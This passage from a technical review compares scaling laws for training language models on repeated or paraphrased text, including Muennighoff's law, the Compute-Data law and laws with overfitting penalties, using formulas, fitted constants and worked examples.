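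Some of the spread in fitted ceilings reflects real differences in training. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 on FineWeb nearly doubled the ceiling, from 7.8 to 14.0, with error margins of about 1 and 2. Changing the corpus to FineWeb-Edu made no detectable difference. Changing the training method can have a much larger effect. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained 100 diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, and fitted a ceiling of 494. They attribute the higher ceiling to the random masking, which gives the model a different prediction task on every pass. When they trained ordinary models on 16 different orderings of each sequence, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of the diffusion models.

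The last column of the table hardly varies, apart from the first row. A planner who intends to make four passes can therefore use almost any of these ceilings, but the data-optimal limit depends on which one is right. For the earlier example of a 937-million-parameter model and 21.3 billion tokens, ceilings of 7.8 and 23.8 both give a predicted loss of 2.40 after four passes, but 2.34 and 2.29 respectively after infinitely many passes.

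The formula also fits poorly on runs with repeated text, where a constant ceiling should be most useful. On FineWeb with ordinary weight decay and R* = 7.8, it explains 58 percent of the variation in loss among these runs. It predicts too low a loss when the model makes many passes over the corpus and when the model is large relative to the corpus, and a single constant cannot correct for both.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested the assumption without fitting a reuse law. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they measured the loss after one pass over many different amounts of fresh text. They then found the token effectiveness η of each repeated run from the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. On the second pass, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every training length. The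 average worth of repeated tokens fell to one half after four to five passes when the model processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after 10 to 12 passes when it processed 300. Under Muennighoff's formula, this half-value point would be the same in every run, at about 25 passes for R* = 15.4 and about 13 for R* = 7.8. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which lowers the value of repeated tokens, so their half-value points may come earlier than a regularized model's would, but the lack of weight decay doesn't explain why the point moves with training length.

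Their measurements are still consistent with the four-pass rule. In their shortest runs, repeated tokens were worth about 0.6 of fresh ones after four passes, whereas R* = 15.4 implies 0.91. For the 937-million-parameter model in the example, that gap changes the loss by only about 0.02 nats, because the loss falls slowly as text is added. So four passes can give almost as low a loss as fresh text even if repeated tokens are worth considerably less.

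Qin and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the ceiling from their own runs. Muennighoff's law, the special case of their framework in which R* doesn't depend on model or corpus size, fitted those runs worse than a ceiling that varies with both. Their law predicts that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the compute-optimal ratio, and that the recommended number of passes falls for larger models and for more tokens per parameter. These predictions are extrapolations, since their largest model had 600 million parameters.

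### Runs in which the loss rises

Because D_eff never falls below U for any η between 0 and 1, the formula can't predict a loss higher than the loss after one pass. However, of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same corpus, 21 ended with a higher loss, including every 16-pass run that processed 20 or fewer tokens per parameter.

In Muennighoff's own 44-pass runs, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. Some smaller models trained on 100 million tokens showed double descent, with the loss rising at 200 passes and falling again with more. Before fitting, the team removed most of the double-descent runs, along with other runs in which too many passes or parameters had raised the loss. They acknowledge that they could not find every such run, because they had trained only one model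 for some corpus sizes.

They defended this choice by arguing that a developer can stop training when the loss stops improving, or use a smaller model, so it is of little use to know exactly how bad an overlong run would get. They also expected better regularization to turn the rise into a plateau, which the formula can represent. They tried a version that lets the loss rise by shrinking the exponents α and β as repetition grows, and fitted it to 296 runs, including the harmful ones. It predicted that the returns from repetition would fade much more slowly than they did, so they dropped it.

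Lovelace's weight-decay runs support the expectation about regularization. At a weight decay of 1.0, the same formula explains 95 percent of the variation among repeated runs, up from 58 percent at 0.1. The argument about stopping is weaker, because the formula shows where returns become small but not where they turn negative. With R* = 15.4, it predicts that a 40-pass run is wasteful but harmless. Stopping a run early also differs from planning a shorter one, because the learning rate will not yet have come down. Chai and Xiong recommend comparing only runs whose schedules were set for their own length, since checkpoints taken midway can rank the options wrongly. Leaving out the harmful runs probably also raises the fitted ceiling, because repetition did the least damage in the remaining runs. Deciding when to stop requires a law whose predicted loss can rise with more passes, such as one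 that adds a penalty for repetition.

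## The Compute-Data law: a discount that depends on model and corpus size

The Compute-Data law, which Qin and colleagues published in July 2026, lets the ceiling vary from run to run but, like Muennighoff's law, cannot predict that extra passes will make a model worse. It is the one-pass law with U + ηD' in place of D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηD')^β

The five constants of the one-pass law are the same for every run. The token effectiveness η varies with the model size N, the tokens per parameter U/N, and the ratio of derived to unique tokens D'/U. If the derived tokens are repeats, D'/U is the number of extra passes R.

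The same formula covers paraphrased text, with its own constants for η. Qin and colleagues do not count the compute used to write the paraphrases, since the paraphrasing can happen outside the training run. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do count it in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*.

### Measuring token effectiveness run by run

Before choosing a formula for η, Qin and colleagues measured it in each run with derived tokens by solving the law for η:

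η = [(B/(L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β) − U]/D'

L is the measured loss, and the constants come from a fit to the one-pass runs.

At a fixed number of extra passes, η fell as tokens per parameter rose, and it fell more steeply for runs with more passes. For a given model and corpus, η also fell with each additional pass, slowly when there were few tokens per parameter and sharply when there were many. The product ηR, the effective data that reuse adds in multiples of the corpus size, rose at first and then levelled off, sooner and at a lower value for larger models. This plateau rules out any formula in which the effective tokens from reuse grow without limit.

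### The exponential form and its ceiling

To match these patterns, η has to start at 1 when repetition begins, and ηR has to approach a finite value. Qin and colleagues chose

η = (R*/R)(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Since D' = RU, putting this into U + ηD' gives U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))], which is exactly Muennighoff's expression for effective tokens. The new part is that the saturation ceiling R* is no longer a constant:

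R* = K(U/N)^ρ N^σ

K sets the overall scale. The exponent ρ determines how the ceiling changes with tokens per parameter at fixed model size, and σ determines how it changes with model size at fixed tokens per parameter.

R* also controls how quickly a run approaches the ceiling, so a run with a low ceiling reaches it early. The formula therefore cannot describe a corpus whose second pass helps little but whose later passes keep helping for a long time.

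The table gives the constants for repetition. The logarithm of K is a natural one.

| Constant | Fitted value | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.35 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| A | 205 | 90 to 676 |
| α | 0.283 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| B | 16,597 | 7,677 to 34,475 |
| β | 0.435 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| log K | 10.93 | 9.7 to 13.5 |
| ρ | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.15 |
| σ | −0.41 | −0.55 to −0.35 |

For paraphrased text, log K is 30.50, ρ is −1.52 and σ is −1.30, so the ceiling falls much faster as models and corpora grow.

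Some of these intervals are very wide, such as the one for log K, which puts K between about 16,000 and 730,000. Taken alone, this range exaggerates the uncertainty. K is the ceiling for a model with one parameter and a corpus of one token, so a small change in either exponent shifts it a great deal. The runs determine the combined effect of such constants more precisely than each constant alone, as Kricheli and colleagues show for A and B.

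The reuse constants also depend on which runs the fit includes. With all 356 runs, log K was 15.92 and σ was −0.63. Dropping the ten worst-fitting runs changed them to 11.15 and −0.41. Dropping twenty more changed them only slightly, to 10.64 and −0.42, whereas β kept rising.

### On a fixed corpus, model size nearly cancels out

Both exponents are negative, and Qin and colleagues conclude that reuse is worth less for larger models and for more abundant text. The statement about larger models holds when tokens per parameter stay fixed, so that the larger model also gets a larger corpus. A developer whose corpus is fixed faces a different situation. Collecting the powers of U and N in the fitted ceiling gives

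R* = K × U^ρ × N^(σ − ρ) ≈ 55,800 × U^(−0.42) × N^0.01

In practice, the fitted ceiling depends on the size of the corpus and hardly at all on the size of the model. Going from 14 million to 600 million parameters on a fixed corpus raises the ceiling by about 4 percent, while doubling the corpus lowers it by 25 percent at any model size.

The data do not firmly establish this, because the intervals for ρ and σ, taken separately, would allow an exponent on N anywhere from −0.40 to +0.36. A simpler ceiling, K × U^ρ, would probably fit nearly as well with one fewer constant, but Qin and colleagues did not test it.

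Another set of runs, by Chai and Xiong, contradicts the near-cancellation. They trained models of several sizes on the same one billion unique tokens. After four passes, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one to a model of 59 million parameters and 0.59 to a model of one billion, while the Compute-Data law gives 0.88 for both. Their models had no weight decay, and larger models overfit a fixed corpus more readily without it, so the gap would probably be narrower with the tuned weight decay that Qin's team used. But the law should get this comparison right if it is meant for planning runs on a fixed corpus, and it may not, because it was fitted mostly along other lines of the grid.

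### Three limits and three regimes

The law contains three simpler laws as limits. With no derived tokens, D' is zero and the one-pass law returns. If the model instead trains on derived tokens without end, ηD' approaches R*U, and the loss approaches the data-optimal limit:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R*)]^β

As the amount of unique text grows without limit, the data term goes to zero. The loss then approaches E + A/N^α, the lowest loss a model of size N can reach on any amount of text.

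For a model of a given size, each limit is a curve of loss against unique tokens. The one-pass curve lies highest, the data-optimal curve below it, and the floor is a horizontal line at the bottom. Qin and colleagues use the curves to define three regimes:

- A run between the one-pass curve and the data-optimal curve is compute-bound. More passes over the same text would still lower its loss.
- A run between the data-optimal curve and the floor is data-bound. Reuse has given all it can, and only more unique text will help a model of that size.
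- A run at the floor is model-bound, and only a larger model will do better.

The distance between the first two curves is the largest improvement that extra compute can give on the corpus without enlarging the model. The table lists the three limits for several combinations, calculated from the fitted constants.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens per parameter | R* | One-pass loss | Data-optimal limit | Model floor |
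|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 20 | 13.6 | 5.44 | 3.70 | 2.92 |
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 20 | 6.4 | 3.41 | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| 600 million | 3 billion | 5 | 7.1 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.02 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 20 | 4.0 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 600 million | 30 billion | 50 | 2.7 | 2.48 | 2.28 | 2.02 |

At 600 million parameters, reuse can lower the loss by 0.75 nats on 3 billion tokens but by only 0.20 on 30 billion. The compute-bound region also shrinks across the rows with 20 tokens per parameter, from 1.74 nats for the smallest model to 0.35 for the largest. It shrinks because a larger corpus has a lower ceiling and a smaller data term for reuse to reduce.

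The regimes have no sharp boundary between them, because a run approaches the data-optimal curve without reaching it. Qin and colleagues therefore count a run as saturated when reuse has added 90 percent of R*. This takes 2.3R* extra passes, and they derive their recommended pass counts from this rule.

They compared the curves with measured losses for models of 30 million parameters. The one-pass runs lay on the upper curve, and the runs with the most derived tokens approached the data-optimal curve. The law was fitted to runs of this kind, so the agreement shows that its shape suits them but is weak evidence that it holds at other sizes. As a stricter check, they fitted the law to the two smallest sizes and predicted the rest. The typical error was 0.079 in log loss, compared with 0.048 on the runs in the fit.

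The data-optimal limit also depends on the training recipe, as well as the corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates the lowest loss that different recipes can reach on 200 million tokens. It finds that the ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match a strongly regularized one, and 5.17 times as much to match one that also averages the predictions of several models. The limit in the Compute-Data law applies to a single model with tuned learning rate and weight decay, and a better recipe could reach a lower loss.

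### A worked example

Take a model of 600 million parameters, the largest size in the study, and a corpus of 12 billion unique tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The ceiling comes from

log R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × log 20 − 0.41 × log(6 × 10^8) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38

so R* is 3.99, the equivalent of about four more corpora of fresh text.

Four passes mean R = 3 and 36 billion derived tokens. Their effectiveness is

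η = (3.99/3) × (1 − e^(−3/3.99)) = 0.70

and the effective tokens are 12 + 0.70 × 36, or about 37 billion. The model has processed 48 billion tokens, so about 11 billion of them were worth nothing.

The size term, A/N^α, is 0.672, which puts the model's loss floor at 2.02. The data term is 0.685 for 12 billion tokens and 0.418 for 37 billion, so the predicted loss falls from 2.71 after one pass to 2.44 after four. One pass over 48 billion fresh tokens would give 2.40.

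| Passes | Average worth of a repeated token (η) | Effective tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no repeats | 12.0 billion | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 22.6 billion | 2.54 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 37.3 billion | 2.44 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 51.6 billion | 2.39 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 58.8 billion | 2.37 |
| No limit | 0 | 59.9 billion | 2.36 |

The first three extra passes give more than three quarters of the loss reduction that reuse can achieve here. Going from four passes to sixteen takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by a further 0.075 nats. After that the run is limited by data. Its loss is 0.34 nats above the floor, and only new text can close that gap at this model size.

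Muennighoff's constant ceiling of 15.4 gives a loss close to that of the Compute-Data law for a short run, but a lower one for a long run. With the same baseline, it predicts a loss of 2.41 after four passes, 0.03 nats below the Compute-Data law, and a data-optimal limit of 2.23, which is 0.14 nats lower. The Compute-Data law thus implies that compute can replace much less text.

The same holds for the 937-million-parameter model with its 21.3 billion tokens, which is somewhat larger than the largest model in the study. The formula gives a ceiling of 3.2. With Besiroglu's baseline constants, the loss falls from 2.53 to 2.42 after four passes and can never go below 2.39. Reuse would then lower the loss by at most 0.14 nats, compared with 0.35 nats if repeated text were as good as fresh text.

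### How nine forms of η compare

To test the choice of formula, Qin and colleagues fitted nine candidates to 108 runs on repeated text. They left out one run at a time, refitted the candidate and measured how well it predicted the missing run. They kept the constants B and β fixed throughout. The table lists each candidate's expression for what reuse adds, in multiples of the corpus. The letters b, c, γ, s and η₀ stand for fitted quantities, and tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

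| What reuse adds (ηR) | Constants for η | Error (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| cR, a fixed discount | 1 | 0.035 |
| cR^(1 − γ) | 2 | 0.032 |
| cR/(1 + bR) | 2 | 0.029 |
| cR/(1 + bR), with c varying with U/N and b with N | 4 | 0.029 |
| η₀R × e^(−R/s), with s varying with U/N | 3 | 0.026 |
| R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* varying with U/N | 2 | 0.026 |
| R*R/(R* + R), with R* varying with U/N and N | 3 | 0.021 |
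| R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* varying with U/N and N | 3 | 0.020 |
| R* × tanh(R/R*), with R* varying with U/N and N | 3 | 0.019 |

The three best forms all let the ceiling vary with both model size and corpus size. Qin and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically and kept the exponential one because it extends Muennighoff's law.

Removing N^σ from the ceiling formula raised the error from 0.020 to 0.026, and removing (U/N)^ρ instead raised it to 0.025. Removing both, which leaves a constant ceiling, raised it to 0.028, 40 percent higher than with the full formula. The paper describes this comparison as one at equal numbers of constants, but the constant ceiling has one and the full formula has three. Testing on runs left out of the fit offsets at least part of the advantage the full formula gets from its extra constants.

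At a loss of 2.44, these errors correspond to about 0.05 nats for the full formula and 0.07 for the constant ceiling. The difference of 0.02 is smaller than the typical spread of 0.027 between repeat runs in Muennighoff's data. It is probably real when averaged over 108 runs, but would be hard to notice in a single run. The errors also differ from the joint fit's typical error of 0.035 on repeated runs, because the two come from different procedures. The table is stronger evidence about which form fits better than about how accurate the law is.

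The three leading forms fit the runs equally well but imply different limits. In the worked example, three extra passes add 2.11 corpora under the exponential form. To give the same figure, the form R*R/(R* + R) needs a ceiling of 7.1 and the tanh form a ceiling of 2.6. Their data-optimal limits would then be 2.30 and 2.42, compared with 2.36 for the exponential form. Matching the forms at a single point overstates the disagreement, because runs with up to 64 passes also constrain the far end of the curve. But most of these long runs use small corpora, so on larger ones the limit depends largely on the assumed shape.

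The comparison gives little evidence on whether too many passes do harm. Of the nine forms, only η₀R × e^(−R/s) has a contribution from reuse that rises, peaks and then declines, so only it can predict a loss that gets worse with more passes. It scored 0.026, the same as the exponential form with a ceiling that also varied only with U/N, which had one fewer constant. Qin and colleagues did not try a declining form that varied with both quantities.

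### Loss and benchmark scores

A law for loss is useful to a developer only if lower loss means a more capable model. Repeating data could break that link, for instance if a model lowered its loss by memorizing phrases. Qin and colleagues checked this on two groups of tasks. Small models answer almost at random on the first group, which included grade-school mathematics, trivia and programming, so the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They expressed it in bits per byte, a version of the loss averaged over bytes of text instead of tokens. On the second group, five tests of reading and common sense, they measured the share of correct answers.

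In both groups, the results for runs with repetition and runs with paraphrased text fell on a single curve when plotted against held-out loss, whatever the model size. Two models with the same loss thus performed about equally well, even if one had trained on repeated text and the other on paraphrases.

This supports using loss as the target for planning, though the models were small and the match is visual, with no reported measure of scatter. Kim et al. (2026), the conference version of the infinite-compute study, similarly found that, at a fixed corpus size, changes chosen to lower held-out loss also improved benchmark results by 9 percent. The slight drop in task scores that Muennighoff and colleagues saw on OSCAR is an exception.

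### The direction of the trend is in dispute

The most distinctive claim of the Compute-Data law is that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Two other studies found the opposite.

Chai and Xiong found that η dropped from about 0.9 at two passes to zero or below at eight when they trained with 5 tokens per parameter. It dropped only to 0.65 when they trained with 300 tokens per parameter. Their ratio counts repeated tokens and Qin's counts unique ones, but the two are proportional for a given number of passes, so the results do conflict.

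Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, trained a model of 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on each of five corpora, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They estimated the number of passes at which training on repeated text was worth three quarters as much as the same amount of training on fresh text. On their fitted line, this number rose from about 4 for the smallest corpus to about 6 for the largest, whereas the Compute-Data law predicts a fall from about 16 to about 7.

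Yan and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In that setting, extra passes help as much as fresh data until their number approaches the logarithm of the number of samples, so a larger dataset can be usefully repeated more times. The proof assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate decays during training, as in most real runs, the advantage of repetition is at most a fixed factor, so the theory gives less support for a benefit that grows with corpus size in practice. Qin and colleagues cite this work as showing that reuse becomes more valuable with model size, but N in the proof is the number of samples, not model size.

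Chai and Xiong point to two of several differences in method that could explain the conflict. First, Qin's team tuned weight decay for each run, up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay protects most where text is scarce for the model's size, which is where Qin's team found repeats to be worth the most. Second, Qin's team obtained η by inverting a fitted law. When Chai and Xiong did the same with their own runs, η showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, although the measured curves showed a clear rise.

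Batch size may also matter. Qin's team gave every run the same batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per training step. One pass over the smallest corpus, 30 million tokens, takes 14 steps, while one pass over 30 billion tokens takes about 14,000. After 14 steps a model has barely started to learn, so nearly any further tokens will help it, even repeated ones. This could make reuse look especially valuable on small corpora and exaggerate the fall in the ceiling as the corpus grows. Too few steps would also be consistent with the high one-pass losses the law gives for small models, such as the 5.44 in the table of limits, where the run has 286 steps. Testing this would require runs on small corpora with smaller batches.

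Chai and Xiong's evidence on the direction of the trend in the ceiling is more direct, because it doesn't depend on a fitted baseline, and Yan's runs agree with it. Qin's runs are closer to how a developer would train on scarce text, because they include the regularization that makes many passes safe. Until someone measures η directly on runs with tuned weight decay, a planner has little reason to trust either direction.

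### What η absorbs and what it cannot show

In the worked example, η is sensitive to errors in the baseline. The typical error on repeated runs is 0.035 in log loss, or about 0.085 nats at a loss of 2.44. For the four-pass run, η would be 0.34 instead of 0.70 if the measured loss were 0.085 nats higher than predicted, and 1.40 if it were 0.085 nats lower.

Values of η above 1 arise when the measured loss is lower than the baseline predicts for the same number of fresh tokens. (Qin and colleagues describe the opposite, a baseline that underestimates the loss.) The exponential form keeps η between 0 and 1 in the final law, so the error shifts K, ρ and σ, and therefore the predicted limit, instead of producing an impossible value of η.

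The problem is worst on large corpora, where planners most need to know η. The data term is small there, so a given error in loss is a larger share of it and produces a larger error in effective tokens. An estimate of η is therefore much less certain from a run with many tokens per parameter than from a run with few, even if both losses are equally accurate.

Under this law, more passes never raise the predicted loss, because ηR only grows with R. Like Muennighoff's formula, the law therefore cannot represent a run whose final loss is higher than its one-pass loss.

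Chai and Xiong tested the effective-token form on all 175 runs of their grid. Its typical error was 13 percent, compared with 3 percent for a law that keeps the one-pass formula and adds a separate penalty for repetition. Fitting the steep rise in loss after many passes over little text raised β to 1.04, whereas the one-pass runs alone gave 0.19. The higher β also worsened the predictions for the one-pass runs. For a model of 23 million parameters trained once on 5 tokens per parameter, the law predicted a loss of 1.79 bits per byte, but the measured loss was 1.28.

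The form fails whatever formula is used for η. With the baseline fixed at its one-pass fit and η free to take any value between 0 and 1 for each run, the typical error on the repeated runs was still 28 percent, because 30 of the 140 had losses above the highest the form allows. All of these runs had fewer than 5 unique tokens per parameter and no weight decay. Qin's team tuned weight decay and reported plateaus instead of rises, so the form fit their runs much better. The Compute-Data law therefore applies to well-regularized training, and developers with less regularized recipes can't use it to foresee these higher losses.

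## Laws in which repetition can raise the loss

Neither Muennighoff's law nor the Compute-Data law can predict a loss that rises with extra passes. Three laws from May and June 2026 allow for overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty that grows with every pass. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu add a term that grows with model size and shrinks as the corpus grows. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu and colleagues predict the loss of a run that uses the best number of passes, which they assume the developer has already found.

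### Why held-out loss can rise while training loss falls

A model can lower its training loss by learning patterns that hold across many texts, such as grammar and common facts, or by memorizing details of particular documents, such as the order of names in one list. Memorization helps little during the first pass, because passages rarely recur. From the second pass on, every document repeats, so having memorized it lowers the training loss directly. But when new text begins like a memorized passage, the model gives too much probability to the memorized ending and too little to the token that actually follows. The held-out loss falls as long as the gains from general patterns outweigh this harm, then rises while the training loss keeps falling.

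Xu and colleagues analyse the problem in a simplified model of text. Each sequence has a part unique to it, a part whose patterns carry over to other sequences, and a token to predict from both. They prove that ordinary training can produce a model that minimizes the training loss while relying almost entirely on the unique part. Larger models can store more of these details, and a small corpus is easier to memorize, so the harm from repetition should depend on N and U as well as on the number of passes.

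### An additive penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues found the shape of their penalty from the errors of the one-pass law. They fitted that law to their one-pass runs, then used it to predict the losses of runs with repetition, counting every repeated token as fresh. The measured losses were higher than the predictions. For a given model and corpus, the difference (the residual) grew as a power of R, and it grew faster for larger models and smaller corpora. A single exponent fitted to all combinations of model and corpus was above 1, so each extra pass added more to the residual than the one before.

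Their simplest law has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

The data term gives repeated tokens full value, and the last term charges for them. A second version raises N/U to a fitted power κ. The full version has four constants, and its penalty is

P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

where δ is an exponent, unrelated to the discount in Muennighoff's law. With a single pass R is zero, and all three versions become exactly the one-pass law.

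The table shows how much of the variation in loss each law explains among runs with repeated text. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants separately to each set of runs.

| Law | New constants | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Muennighoff's C4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount on tokens | 1 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Penalty, one constant | 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty, two constants | 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
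| Penalty, four constants | 4 | 99% | 99% | 96% |

These percentages are for the same runs used to fit the constants, but extra flexibility cannot explain the improvement, because the simplest penalty adds as many constants as the fixed discount. A separate penalty also fit Chai and Xiong's 175 runs better than effective tokens did. Lovelace's team trained the configurations that each law recommends, and the penalty law's configurations had the lowest loss.

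The constants transfer less well than the formula. P is 0.0231 on FineWeb and 0.0218 on FineWeb-Edu, but 0.0029 on the C4 runs, which used a different architecture, tokenizer and training code. The exponent δ is 1.68 on FineWeb but only 1.04 on C4, where each pass adds nearly the same penalty as the one before. P also depends on the training recipe. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts it by about 70 percent. Developers would have to refit the penalty to their own runs.

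### A worked example and a stopping point

Take a model of 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, so that R is 7. The fitted FineWeb constants are P = 3.271 × 10^−7, δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.6355. The penalty is

3.271 × 10^−7 × 7^1.675 × (250 million/(200 million)^0.6355)^1.345 = 3.271 × 10^−7 × 26.0 × 15,850 = 0.135 nats

Refitting to resampled runs changes this figure by about 0.014 nats, although P alone is poorly determined, as is K in the Compute-Data law. The one-constant version gives 0.0231 × 7 × 1.25 = 0.20 nats, about 50% more.

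The next table shows the same model as it makes more passes over the corpus. The floor and the size term contribute 2.49 nats in every row. The last column gives the values from Muennighoff's formula, with its ceiling of 7.8 fitted to the same runs.

| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss | Loss under the fixed discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
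| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.11 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two laws give nearly the same predictions up to eight passes and then diverge. Sixteen passes are worse than four under the penalty law but the best choice in the table under the fixed discount.

The penalty includes the falling value of repeated text as well as any damage from repetition, because the data term counts repeats as fresh text. Under the fixed discount, which includes no overfitting, the predicted loss after eight passes is also 0.09 nats higher than for fresh text. Much of the 0.135 nats in the example may therefore reflect the lower value of repeats rather than damage. The penalty law predicts a rise in loss only where the penalty grows faster than the data term falls.

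That condition gives a stopping point. For the one-constant version, setting the slope with respect to R to zero gives

best number of passes = [βB × U^(1 − β)/(PN)]^(1/(1 + β))

With the FineWeb constants, the best number of passes for the example is 8.4, or just under 8 in the four-constant version. Doubling the corpus raises the best number of passes by 32 percent, and doubling the model lowers it by 38 percent.

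The effect of corpus size agrees with Chai and Xiong and with Yan's team, but contradicts the Compute-Data law, under which larger corpora saturate after fewer passes. Lovelace's runs used a fixed weight decay, so tuning it might have reversed the trend, but the runs of Xu and colleagues suggest otherwise. They tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for every combination of model and corpus. Their 72-million-parameter model did best with 32 passes over 100 million tokens and 64 over 400 million, and their 1.4-billion-parameter model did best with 16 and 32 passes over the same corpora. This evidence is coarse, because they varied the number of passes only by factors of two. It is also indirect, because the best number of passes is not the same as the value of a repeated token. But none of their five model sizes did best with fewer passes over a larger corpus.

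### A law with an upper limit on the loss

The additive penalty has no upper limit. In the example, after about 80 passes the predicted loss exceeds 10.4 nats, the loss of a model that gives all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. Lovelace's FineWeb runs stop at 16 passes, so this prediction is far outside the data, but it shows that the formula fails under heavy repetition. The one-pass law has a similar fault, because its predicted loss grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero.

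Bryant and Liu build the limit into their formula. They call the loss of the know-nothing model the uninformed baseline, L₀, which is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

with

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

Here D is the total number of tokens processed, U(1 + R). The first term of h is large when the model is too small, the second when training is too short, and the third when the model is large for its corpus. As h grows from 0 to infinity, h/(1 + h) rises from 0 toward 1, so the loss rises from E toward L₀ and never exceeds it. The law has eight fitted constants, not counting L₀, which the vocabulary fixes.

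Only the second term contains the number of passes, and it always falls as D grows. More passes therefore never raise the loss in this law. What can raise it is a larger model on a fixed corpus. With unlimited passes the second term vanishes, and the best model size is where the other two balance:

best N = (αa × U^δ/(γc))^(1/(α + γ))

With the constants fitted to Muennighoff's runs, the best model size for a corpus of 795 million tokens is about 590 million parameters, with a loss of 3.05. Even with unlimited compute, a model a tenth of that size reaches a loss of 3.60, and one ten times larger reaches 4.02. The exact optimum is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for γ runs from 0.61 to 1.70.

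Bryant and Liu chose this form because they wanted to predict the lowest held-out loss at any point in training, which a developer can obtain by keeping the best saved version of the model. But for three of their own four sets of experiments, they recorded the loss at the end of each run, which can rise with too many passes over the corpus.

The law approximately reduces to the Chinchilla formula when training makes a single pass over the data, h is at most about 0.1, and the overfitting term is negligible. The size and data constants are then A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b. At h = 0.05, the approximation error is about 0.02 nats. Unlike Lovelace's penalty, the overfitting term does not disappear after one pass. Bryant and Liu defend this by citing evidence that large models memorize text they have seen only once.

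### Testing the bounded law

Bryant and Liu trained simple multilayer networks on handwritten digits, image-recognition networks on small photographs, Fourier neural operators on a fluid-flow problem, and small transformers on children's stories. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and made as many as 5,000 passes over their data. The training took about 206 GPU-hours in total. Bryant and Liu also refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs, including those of Hoffmann's and Muennighoff's teams.

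For each of the nine sets, they withheld the roughly one-tenth of runs with the most compute, fitted six laws to the rest and predicted the missing losses, then repeated the test withholding the runs with the most unique data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, ahead of the best rival by a median factor of 1.5. On Muennighoff's runs with the most compute, its typical error in the log of the loss was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for Muennighoff's law and 0.093 for the one-pass law. Even an error of 0.060 is large for planning, since it is about 0.18 nats at a loss of 3.

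The law's error was 0.183, against 0.079 for Muennighoff's, on the runs that used the most compute in the children's-stories experiment. That experiment is the only one of Bryant and Liu's own that trains language models. The models may have overfitted, which would explain the result, because the losses were measured at the end of training and a law whose predicted loss cannot rise with more passes would fit them badly. Bryant and Liu did not compare their law with Lovelace's penalty.

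They also removed parts of the formula. Without the overfitting term, the error on the fitted runs rose from 0.076 to 0.247 on the children's stories and from 0.128 to 0.247 on Muennighoff's runs. Replacing the saturating fraction with another curve of similar shape made almost no difference. On Hoffmann's one-pass runs, the overfitting term supplies 64 percent of h in the middle of the grid, although those runs repeat almost no text. U and D are equal when there is only one pass, so the fit cannot separate overfitting from short training, and the term acts as a second data term. The term's constants measure overfitting only if the grid includes runs that repeat text.

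### SoftQ and the best loss for each corpus

Xu and colleagues found that enlarging the corpus from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowered the loss more for larger models. The additive one-pass law cannot represent this difference. A small model can learn little more than the smaller corpus offers, so it benefits less from the extra text than a large one does.

Their SoftQ law builds on a theory that language modelling consists of many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. A model learns skills until it runs out of either parameters or text, and the scarcer of the two sets the loss. SoftQ turns this into a smooth formula:

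L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss switches from being limited by parameters to being limited by text. If text is unlimited, the loss above E shrinks as N^(−α), and if the model is unlimited, it shrinks as U^(−α/(1 + α)). As in Skaling, the formula raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power.

Xu and colleagues compared the laws on 20 combinations of model and corpus. They then fitted the laws to corpora of up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. They repeated the comparison on runs from the earlier infinite-compute study. The table gives the typical error in nats.

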